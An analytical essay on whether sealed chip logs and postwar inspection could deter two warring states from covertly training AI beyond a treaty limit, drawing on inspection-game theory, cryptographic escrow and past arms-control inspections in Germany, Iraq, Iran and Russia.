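# Whether the Prospect of Postwar Inspection Deters Covert AI Development in Wartime

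## How sealed records would allow AI development to be inspected after a war

Delayed inspection is a possible fallback for international agreements that limit artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that sign such an agreement will want to check on one another, but a war between them would probably end those checks. Under delayed inspection, equipment in each country's data centres keeps recording through the war, and inspectors open the records once the fighting stops. This is meant to deter governments from cheating during the war, because they would expect to be exposed afterwards.

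Suppose two rival powers, A and B, each own 100,000 advanced AI chips and have each promised not to train any system with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without the other's consent. Each declares its large training runs and admits the other's inspectors. In the third year they go to war over a disputed territory. Both expel the other's inspectors, much as Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty during its war in Ukraine and Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the air strikes of June 2025. The data centres keep running, and sealed devices inside them keep recording logs that nobody abroad can read. Two years later, a ceasefire obliges both sides to hand over the logs. A's government knew all along that this might happen. The question is whether that knowledge would have deterred it from covert AI development, meaning secret work on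 AI that breaches the agreement.

### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The run repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for logging the use of AI chips.

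Large models require many chips, partly because of the amount of computation involved. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip and the usual unit for counting computing power (hence "H100-equivalents"), performs about 10^15 operations a second on Shavit's figures. A single H100 would need more than three thousand years to reach the limit that A and B have set, while 100,000 of them could reach it in under twelve days if none were idle. A large model also needs more memory than one chip has, so engineers split the weights into shards across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. This requires faster links than gaming hardware has.

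A large training run needs buildings, electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors can look for all of these, but they cannot tell from outside what the chips are computing. A model for drug design and a model for breaking into computer networks may need the same hardware, which is why the proposals rely on logs.

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts work at random moments, perhaps once in ten days. It copies the part of the model's weights then in memory to the owner's storage and keeps a short fingerprint of the copy. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The owner must also keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Later, an inspector picks a chip, reads its fingerprints, asks for the matching copies and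 transcripts, and tests whether the training described would have produced those weights. Shavit leaves the design of a reliable test as an open research problem.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a random draw of *n* chips misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose A trained a system of twice the permitted size and, to hide it, spread the run over two years of war to use as few chips as possible. It would still need about 3,200 of its 100,000 chips, and each of those would hold dozens of incriminating fingerprints. A draw of 150 chips would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Waiting until after the war does not weaken this check and may strengthen it, because fingerprints accumulate. But this result holds only if the chips and the owner's files survive the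 war and B knows of every chip A has.

A different use of the same records becomes harder the longer a war lasts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Over a two-year war, A's chips supply 73 million chip-days. One run at the limit takes about 1.2 million, so a register that leaves even 1.6 percent of the time unexplained could hide one. With a million chips, that figure falls to 0.16 percent. Inspectors on site could investigate each gap in the week it appeared, but after a ceasefire they would have to examine two years of crashes, repairs and bomb damage at once.

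Logs also cover only part of verification, which means checking that the parties keep the rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared computing was what its owner said it was and establishing that no large undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Logs can help with both tasks in known data centres. For hidden ones, inspectors would need other evidence, such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues list. Interviews, at least, remain possible after a war if the staff are alive and willing to talk.

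### How to seal a record and open it later

A record is tamper-evident if altering or deleting any part of it leaves a trace that an inspector can notice. In escrow, a party commits to information now and discloses it later, on agreed terms.

Arms control specialists worked out a version of escrow before anyone applied the idea to AI chips. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses the case of North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of its nuclear sites, and North Korea feared that the list would serve as a target map. Under the paper's proposal, North Korea would keep the list and publish only its hash, a short number computed from a file of any length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the file or find a second file that gives the same number. When North Korea later showed the list,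 anyone could hash it again and check that the number matched, since changing even one digit of the list would change the result. The scheme arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, so that the owner can open one entry and prove that it belonged to the original list without exposing the rest.

In the war between A and B, the method would let A keep its own logs while B held only the hashes. A would give away no military secrets during the fighting, but could not rewrite the logs afterwards without B noticing. Philippe and colleagues also include in the sealed file a random number supplied by an outside party, which proves that the owner sealed the file after that number became known. If A published one combined hash every day, B would have an earliest and a latest date for each record, so A could not fabricate two years of innocent logs in the week before the ceasefire.

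A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), applies the same principle to a data centre's cables. A device on every cable between the chips and the outside world would hash and time-stamp all the data that passes. The other side would receive only the hashes, while the owner would keep the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires and produce whatever an auditor later requests. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design on hardware. It also requires someone to watch the building for hidden cables that would bypass the device, and a state at war is unlikely to let enemy inspectors stay there.

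Wartime raises other difficulties that peacetime designs do not face. In one version of Shavit's scheme, each chip sends its fingerprint to a trusted server and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. The chips therefore stop if the connection is cut, which no state at war would accept. The alternative is to store fingerprints inside the chip, where the state being inspected would have years of undisturbed access to them. Shavit concedes that a well-equipped state can defeat a chip's protections under those conditions, and relies instead on tamper-evident packaging and the damage that most such attacks leave behind. Such evidence of tampering suits an inspection after the fact, but nobody has tested whether it would survive two years of work by a national laboratory.

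The cost of storage looks like less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data from ordinary use of a large model for a month adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of running it. By the same arithmetic, the figure stays below 1 percent over three years. Secrecy is a harder problem. For sensitive data they suggest storage periods of perhaps only days, but a government using AI to plan operations would have to keep evidence of its own war effort for years so that it could later be examined on an enemy's behalf. They propose secure facilities that check data without showing it to the inspectors, but these also have yet to be built.

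Even a perfect seal shows only that a record has not changed since its owner sealed it. The record may have been false or incomplete to begin with, and A could still burn its files and blame an air raid. Shavit argues that in peacetime a refusal to produce records would itself indicate guilt, as in a financial audit. After a war, though, an air raid might really have destroyed them.

### What live monitoring can do that delayed inspection cannot

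Live monitoring means inspection and measurement that can reveal a violation while it is happening. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the machines, so that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide. Shavit notes that inspectors can also catch a run before it is complete by looking for runs at a fraction of the real limit and sampling chips on a rolling basis.

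Suppose B's inspectors discover in March that A has spent a third of the permitted operations on a run it never declared. The system is still unfinished. B can protest, threaten sanctions or prepare to retaliate, and A can still switch the machines off. The inspectors have given B a response window, the time between the discovery of a violation and the point after which no response can undo its effect. They do not compel A to do anything, since detecting a violation and acting on it are separate tasks, as Baker and colleagues stress.

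With delayed inspection, that window may have closed before anyone opens the logs. A could have had its forbidden system for eighteen months, and B could not count on confiscating it because, as Shavit points out, people can copy a trained model's weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware. Since exposure can bring punishment but comes too late to interrupt the training run, delayed inspection can prevent cheating only by deterrence, that is, by making A expect to lose more than it would gain.

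Sealed logs also give B very little reassurance while the war lasts. An agreement to hold back is easier to keep when each side has grounds to believe that the other is keeping it. B's intelligence services might still learn something, but B could learn nothing from the logs until the ceasefire. A government that suspects its enemy of racing ahead has a motive to race as well, and the prospect of reading the enemy's logs two years later does not obviously remove that motive.

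### Verification proposals in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, has inspections in force, but there are proposals, some of them ambitious. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. The agreement centres on verification because the parties do not trust one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys technical ways to enforce limits on computing power, from chip tracking to on-site inspection, but does not address legal and sovereignty problems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such methods first on export controls, where governments already have a use for them.

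According to amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself. They say that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will require more research and testing.

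The US and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary's account of that understanding mentions no inspections (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), and neither side had explained how it would work when Udinmwen (2026) reported on it in *Trump and Xi agreed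 to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The state of the technology matters more for wartime records than for ordinary verification. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they were hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments could send people to count chips and install cameras almost at once. War rules out that access, so sealed logs would have to work unattended and under an adversary's control. The devices that might do this are among the least developed of the proposed verification tools.

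Suppose engineers do build hardware that keeps sealed logs, and A and B install it before their war. A's leaders might still cheat, for reasons better hardware would not remove. They may expect the forbidden system to win them the war, and a victor can refuse to open its logs. They may think exposure would do them little harm because it would come years later, from an enemy with other grievances to settle. And inspectors may discover the violation in the logs only after A has built a system that its own developers cannot control, when punishing A would no longer remove the danger.

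## The argument that later inspection deters, premise by premise

An inspection that A's leaders do not foresee, or do not take seriously, has no effect on their decision to cheat or comply. The argument that delayed inspection will deter them has five premises:

1. An inspection will take place after the war.
2. The inspectors will find the violation.
3. A penalty will follow.
4. The people who decide whether to cheat care now about a penalty that lies years ahead.
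5. The expected penalty, after allowance for delay and for everything that might prevent it, exceeds the gain from cheating.

Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that detection alone is not enough to deter violations, because a violator that expects to gain more than it will suffer has no reason to stop.

### The deterrence condition

The premises combine into a single inequality. Delayed inspection deters cheating when

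*G* < *I* × *D* × *P* × *d* × *L*

where

- *G* is the gain from cheating, compared with keeping the agreement;
- *I* is the probability that an inspection takes place if A has cheated;
- *D* is the probability that the inspectors find the violation if they inspect;
- *P* is the probability that a penalty follows if they find it;
- *d* is the discount for delay, from 1 (a later loss weighs as much as an immediate one) down to 0 (it weighs nothing);
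- *L* is the loss that the penalty would impose, in the same units as *G*.

All of these are the leaders' own estimates. The words "if A has cheated" in the definition of *I* matter because a covert system that wins the war for A also makes it less likely that anyone will inspect A.

Suppose A's leaders put the chance of an inspection at 0.5, the chance that it finds the forbidden training run at 0.8 and the chance of a penalty after that at 0.5. They expect the penalty to arrive five years after their decision, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. If each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining weight, *d* is 0.9^5, or 0.59. (Dividing by 1.1 for each year gives 0.62, which changes little.) The product of the four factors is about 0.118, so the penalty must be about 8.5 times the gain. These numbers are invented, and they only show how the condition behaves when one factor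 changes:

| Change to the base case | Product of the four factors | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 8.5 |
| Inspection certain (*I* = 1) | 0.236 | 4.2 |
| Inspection unlikely (*I* = 0.1) | 0.024 | 42 |
| Detection certain (*D* = 1) | 0.148 | 6.8 |
| Detection half as likely (*D* = 0.4) | 0.059 | 17 |
| Penalty certain (*P* = 1) | 0.236 | 4.2 |
| Delay of one year (*d* = 0.9) | 0.180 | 5.6 |
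| Delay of ten years (*d* = 0.35) | 0.070 | 14 |
| Discount of 30 percent a year for five years (*d* = 0.17) | 0.034 | 30 |

Better seals and logs mainly raise *D*. In this example, perfect hardware would reduce the necessary penalty only from 8.5 to 6.8 times the gain, while guaranteeing that the inspection happens would halve it. That ranking depends on the starting values. If *D* started at 0.2, the penalty would have to be 34 times the gain, and improving the hardware would help most. Because the factors multiply, the lowest one offers the most room for improvement, and the argument fails if any of them is near zero.

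The inequality leaves out the risk that inspectors may also condemn a state that kept the agreement. Bomb damage and missing files can look like concealment. The penalty deters A only to the extent that cheating makes A more likely to be punished. If inspectors would wrongly find a violation in 20 percent of inspections of an honest state, subtracting that risk from *D* leaves 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the necessary penalty rises to about 11 times the gain. Treating every gap in the logs as proof of guilt would therefore raise *D* but not necessarily strengthen deterrence, because honest states would also be condemned more often.

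### What inspection games add

The inequality treats the chance of inspection as fixed, but the inspector also makes choices. Inspection games are mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources chooses how to check and the inspected party chooses whether to cheat. They began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Inspection games* (2002). The solution to such a game is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

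Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket checks on public transport. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.20. If every passenger paid, the transport company would stop checking to save money. Passengers would then stop paying, and checks would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium the company checks 5 percent of passengers, which makes the expected fine equal to the fare. Two percent of passengers travel without a ticket, which makes the average fine from a check equal to its cost. Some cheating remains because without it the inspector would have no reason to inspect.

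B would face a similar problem after the war. Demanding A's logs could endanger a fragile ceasefire, and B might decide not to take that risk if it thought A had probably not cheated. A's leaders can foresee this during the war and cheat because of it.

A binding commitment can remove this remaining cheating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy in advance can induce full compliance, even where inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Some inspection games also don't produce this partial cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) report in *Inspection Games over Time* that in the games they analyse where inspectors count items and raise no false alarms, the inspected party either complies or cheats outright, except exactly at the threshold between the two. To make inspection a binding commitment, A and B should write the opening of the logs into the agreement as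 an automatic duty rather than leave it to B's judgement after the ceasefire, though it is uncertain whether such a duty would survive a war.

These results also depend on the inspector having inspections left. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, where each inspection catches only a violation in the same period. With two periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third, and the inspected party cheats in that period with probability one third. If the inspector inspects in the first period and finds nothing, the inspected party knows there will be no inspection in the second and cheats for certain. Once no inspections are left, it can cheat in every remaining period in which cheating is useful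 to it.

A state that expels inspectors at the outbreak of war puts its rival in that position. Sealed logs are meant to prevent this, because a single later inspection could cover every month of the fighting.

### How much a late finding is worth

Whether one late inspection can replace many earlier ones depends on how much the cheater gains before it is caught. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a setting close to delayed inspection. As Avenhaus summarises it, a thorough inspection at the end of a period, say a year, detects any violation with certainty, and the cheater gains more the longer detection takes. With no other inspections, the inspected party complies if the penalty exceeds what it could gain over the whole year. A perfect inspection halfway through the year halves the penalty needed, because no violation can then go undetected for more than six months. If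 the inspected party cannot observe when this interim inspection happens, the penalty needed falls further, to about 37 percent of the full-year gain.

War prevents the interim inspections, so only the final one remains. Avenhaus and Canty's model therefore gives the best case for sealed logs, in which inspection, detection and punishment are all certain, leaders do not discount the future, and the condition reduces to *G* < *L*. The 8.5 in the invented example measures how far doubt and delay can move a real case from this best case.

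A stricter way of counting gives late findings no value. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) analyse violations that inspectors must detect within a "critical time" for the agreement to serve its purpose. In their game, a cheater found after the critical time receives the same payoff as one who is never found. The idea of a critical time comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into bomb components, and Avenhaus and Krieger give its figures as seven days for plutonium metal and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. For a covert training run, the critical time might end when A has a working system and has copied its weights. If the war lasts beyond that point, the prospect of inspectors reading sealed logs afterwards deters nobody under this accounting.

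The two approaches differ on whether anyone will punish a violation that nobody can undo. The case for delayed inspection assumes that someone will, and it requires a larger penalty than live monitoring would. In Avenhaus's basic arms control model, a detected cheater suffers a penalty *L* and loses the gain *G* from the violation, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). Under delayed inspection, the cheater has already had the gain, so the probability of punishment must exceed *G*/*L*, and must be higher still if the cheater discounts later penalties. If the penalty is twice the gain, the thresholds are one third for live inspection and one half for delayed inspection. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, sufficiently reliable live inspection can still deter cheating, but even perfectly reliable delayed inspection cannot.

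*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to pause frontier AI development, and either may secretly break the pause. If the other country finds out within its response window, it restarts its own programme and the cheater is back in an open race. In Gan's illustrative units, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. A 32 percent chance of detection within the window is enough to make cheating no better than compliance. Gan includes no fine, sanction or other punishment, so the only deterrent is the prospect of losing the expected lead.

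If the war outlasts the window, inspectors cannot get a finding from sealed logs within it. In Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but only 5.7 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing while development stands still. A late finding leaves the cheater with its 3.2, so a separate penalty would have to outweigh the extra 0.7 it gained by cheating. With the product of 0.118 from the base case, that penalty would have to be about 5.9, whereas Gan values a country's survival and its sole strategic control together at only 5. The paper acknowledges that it has no evidence for these values, and other payoffs would give other results. The comparison still shows how much deterrence in the model depended on prompt detection. Gan also notes that discounting would reduce the cheater's loss from a late finding, and so would require still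 more monitoring.

### What these models assume that a war removes

Inspection games grew out of peacetime verification, so applying them to a war is an analogy. Avenhaus and Krieger list their assumptions, and several of them do not hold when the inspector and the inspected party are at war.

Avenhaus and Krieger's inspection period has a known length, such as a calendar year, and ends with a thorough check that is certain to find any violation. A and B would not know when their war would end, whether the losing government would survive it or which data centres would still be standing. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that certain detection is an idealisation even in peacetime. After a war, the final inspection would be the only one, and no later visit could correct its errors.

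The inspector in these games is also not a party to the dispute. It may have a small budget, but the inspected party cannot defeat it, occupy its territory or bargain with it over prisoners. A and B, however, would each be an inspector, a suspect and a belligerent. Each might prefer not to inspect the other's logs if it had to open its own in return.

The hardest assumption to replace is that the payoffs stay fixed. In peacetime models, a successful violation benefits the cheater but does not change the rules inspectors work under. In a war, the gain might be a military advantage that decides whether an inspection takes place and who imposes the penalty. A larger *G* would then come with a smaller *I* and *P*. The inequality still holds if A's leaders estimate all three together, but changing one factor at a time, as in the table, will understate how quickly deterrence weakens as the stakes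 rise.

### Why deterrence does not provide reassurance

So far we have assumed that A wants to cheat and needs a reason not to. But A might prefer that both sides hold back, perhaps because it fears an uncontrollable system as much as it fears B, and might race only to avoid being left behind. A would then need reassurance that B is holding back too, which live monitoring would have provided.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes three effects of weak verification. Weak verification deters states less, gives them more reason to break the agreement before their rivals do, and makes it less likely that anyone will stop a violation in progress. Sealed logs address only the loss of deterrence.

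Without reassurance, a side that prefers mutual restraint may still race, as an invented example shows. Suppose A values the outcome at 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if only A races, 2 if both race and −2 if only B races. A would hold back if it were sure that B would too. If A thinks that B is racing with probability *s*, holding back is worth 4 − 6*s* on average and racing is worth 3 − *s*, so A holds back only if *s* is below 20 percent.

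Suppose A begins the war with a suspicion of 30 percent. Under live monitoring, A gets a clean result from an inspection that would expose a violation 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's suspicion falls to about 8 percent, and A holds back without needing to be threatened. With sealed logs, A gets no clean result, so its suspicion stays at 30 percent or rises with each rumour from its intelligence services. Racing is then worth 0.5 more to A than holding back.

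Fear of punishment can make up the difference, but only if the penalty is large. With the base product of 0.118, deterring A from cheating would take a penalty of about 4.2, which is more than the full value A places on mutual restraint. If A's suspicion reaches 50 percent, the penalty must be about 13. These figures also assume that A would be punished even if B had cheated too. If neither side would be punished when both had cheated, the penalties would have to be about 6 and 25. The threat would then be weakest for a government convinced that its enemy was already racing, because that government would expect to escape punishment.

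Sealed logs could lower A's suspicion indirectly. A knows that B's leaders face inspection too and may conclude that they are afraid to cheat. But A would have to guess every term in B's inequality: how likely B thinks an inspection is, how far ahead its leaders look, and how much they would gain from a forbidden system. That gain changes with the course of the war. If B is losing, A has good reason to think that B's expected gain has grown and that its leaders care less about the distant future.

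B has to make the same guesses about A. Even if neither government wants to race, A will race if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B has become too suspicious of A to hold back. B can reason the same way, and each side's precautions then confirm the other's fears. Better deterrence does not necessarily prevent this. In Gan's game, both countries racing remains an equilibrium even when there is enough monitoring to support a mutual pause, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

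Deterrence and reassurance also require different chances of detection. At the 32 percent that Gan finds sufficient to deter, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government may accept that risk if it is confident that its rival calculates as Gan assumes. But if it doubts this, and would lose the war if the assumption were wrong, it would want a much higher chance of catching the violation in time.

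## Whether an inspection would take place and find the violation

The deterrence condition includes the chance that inspectors get in after the war (*I*) and the chance that they then find the violation (*D*). No AI agreement has been through a war, so the evidence for both comes by analogy from other weapons. The closest cases are Germany after 1918, Iraq after 1991, Iran since 2025 and the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia.

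### Inspections forced on defeated states

Victors have seldom inspected the states they defeated. In *From Versailles to Baghdad*, Tanner (1992) finds surprisingly few formal postwar arms controls given the number of wars in the twentieth century. Some victors had already destroyed or captured the loser's weapons. In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and did not need an inspection regime. After the Falklands war, Britain had neither the military power nor the motivation to limit Argentina's forces. Inspection appealed to victors who had not destroyed the loser's forces and did not want to fight on, as in 1918 and 1991. Tanner considers only wars with a clear winner and loser, so the study does not show how often inspections follow a stalemate.

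The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies about as much access as any treaty could. Their inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. The German government had to supply every document the inspectors considered necessary and pay for the whole operation, according to the articles and notes in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The naval commission worked until September 1924 and the military one until January 1927, more than eight years after the armistice.

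According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, a newspaper column, 337 inspectors placed 7,000 factories under supervision, and the Allies destroyed 33,384 cannons and 87,240 machine guns. But the inspectors also missed violations, as German liaison officers warned sites before they arrived and people moved arms from depot to depot. Inspectors found 600 gun barrels behind a factory's secret walls, but only an explosion that killed 11 people revealed that a chemical factory was still making weapons.

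*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the British and French governments both thought this supervision worked. But important parts of the inspectors' own report described hidden arms, new fortifications and a militarised police force, according to *GERMANY’S OBLIGATIONS*, a 1933 press report. The Allies kept those parts secret from 1927 until a Belgian senator secured their publication in 1933. Both views could be right, because inspectors who destroy 33,000 cannons and miss several hundred have still largely disarmed a country. But inspectors of an AI agreement who miss a single large training run may have missed the whole violation.

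In Iraq, the United Nations made disarmament a condition of the 1991 ceasefire and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to carry it out alongside the IAEA. Coe and Vaynman describe two opposite errors. First, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Outsiders learned of them only in 1995, four years into the inspections, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that they were continuing. The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because they knew Iraq was good at hiding things and so a lack of evidence did little to reassure them. The United States established that the programmes had been suspended only after it invaded Iraq.

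Sealed logs might have helped correct the first error sooner, because the evidence in them would not have depended on a family quarrel. But they would have helped only if Iraq had declared the biological laboratories and allowed someone to install recording devices there.

### Inspections of states that nobody occupied

Iran's case is closer to the war between A and B, because its government survived and still controls its territory. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. At the time, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified nearly all of it. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

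The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) describes what happened next. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the agency's board adopted a resolution calling for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement.

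On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. By June it had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, ten that were still closed to inspectors had not been damaged in the June 2025 attacks, so bombing alone cannot explain the lack of access.

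Later announcements changed little. The American vice president said on 22 June 2026 that Iran would let inspectors return, but Iran replied the next day that it had no plans to let them into the bombed facilities (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In August, state media reported that the head of Iran's nuclear programme had said the agency would first need an approved protocol for inspections in wartime (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). On 19 November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran was still rejecting their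 demands at the end of the month (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

A war can make the declaration of a facility almost useless. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

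New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down even though its two parties were not at war with each other. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with the suspension still in place, so the United States had no treaty right to check the missing years afterward. An AI agreement could avoid this gap by stating that the duty to hand over wartime logs outlasts the agreement, but B would then have a legal claim with no means of enforcing it.

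Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, but the two countries that admitted inspectors, Germany and Iraq, had lost wars to coalitions that could threaten to use force again. Iran and Russia were able to refuse inspectors and did so. If A's leaders expect the war to end in a ceasefire between two intact governments, the 50 percent chance of inspection in the earlier example seems too high.

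Sealed logs might do better than this record suggests, because handing over a file exposes less than admitting foreigners to a bombed site, and because each side would get the other's logs in return. Germany, Iraq and Iran had nothing comparable to gain. However, New START was also reciprocal, and Russia still stopped participating.

### Why opening the logs can be dangerous

A state may refuse inspection even when it is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also expose military weaknesses, and that this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

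In one model, a state can arm secretly while another watches it. The watching state needs a high enough chance of detecting the secret programme to make cheating not worthwhile. But inspectors may also learn where the inspected state keeps its forces or how weak they are. If they learn too much, the watching state does better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The two states can agree only if some level of access would deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

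Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in any one period, and that success is worth five times what the cheater loses if the agreement collapses. Success would be discovered and would also end the agreement. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the programme, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 44 percent chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt in the same period, because the expected loss (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44) then roughly equals the expected gain (0.1 × 5). Now suppose that any access giving inspectors more than a 30 percent chance of detection would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. If access revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation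 to cheat.

Iraq faced a severe version of this problem. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, the presidential palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Britain had similarly resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would show how far its stocks of war material had run down.

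Sealed logs avoid this problem until A has to open them. Some of A's secrets will be out of date by then, such as the plans for a battle fought two years earlier. But the logs could also reveal secrets that still matter, including which data centres did military work, how much computing power survived and how A uses its AI systems. A would worry about revealing these for as long as it thought the war might resume, as happened to Iran, whose second war began eight months after the first one ended.

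Advances in AI could increase the danger that an inspection reveals other secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to tamper-evident records of chip use and points out that better analytical tools make it easier both to detect violations and to infer other secrets. When A seals a log, it cannot know how much B's software will be able to extract from it several years later.

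Negotiators have sometimes worked around such problems. In the 1980s the United States first proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to visit missile sites anywhere and at any time, but then decided this would expose too many of its own secrets. It later proposed permanent inspection of a single production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations. The secure facilities proposed for checking AI logs would serve the same purpose as that sensor, if engineers can build them. They too might make inspection more acceptable but reduce the chance of detection.

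How much uncertainty to accept is then a political question. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven; neither figure came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Chips that no log covers

Even if A opens its logs and they show no violation, this clears only the chips A declared, because a random sample cannot include undeclared ones.

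*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines how many chips might escape a register. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each performed like an H100, 1 percent of them could finish a run at A and B's limit in about four months.

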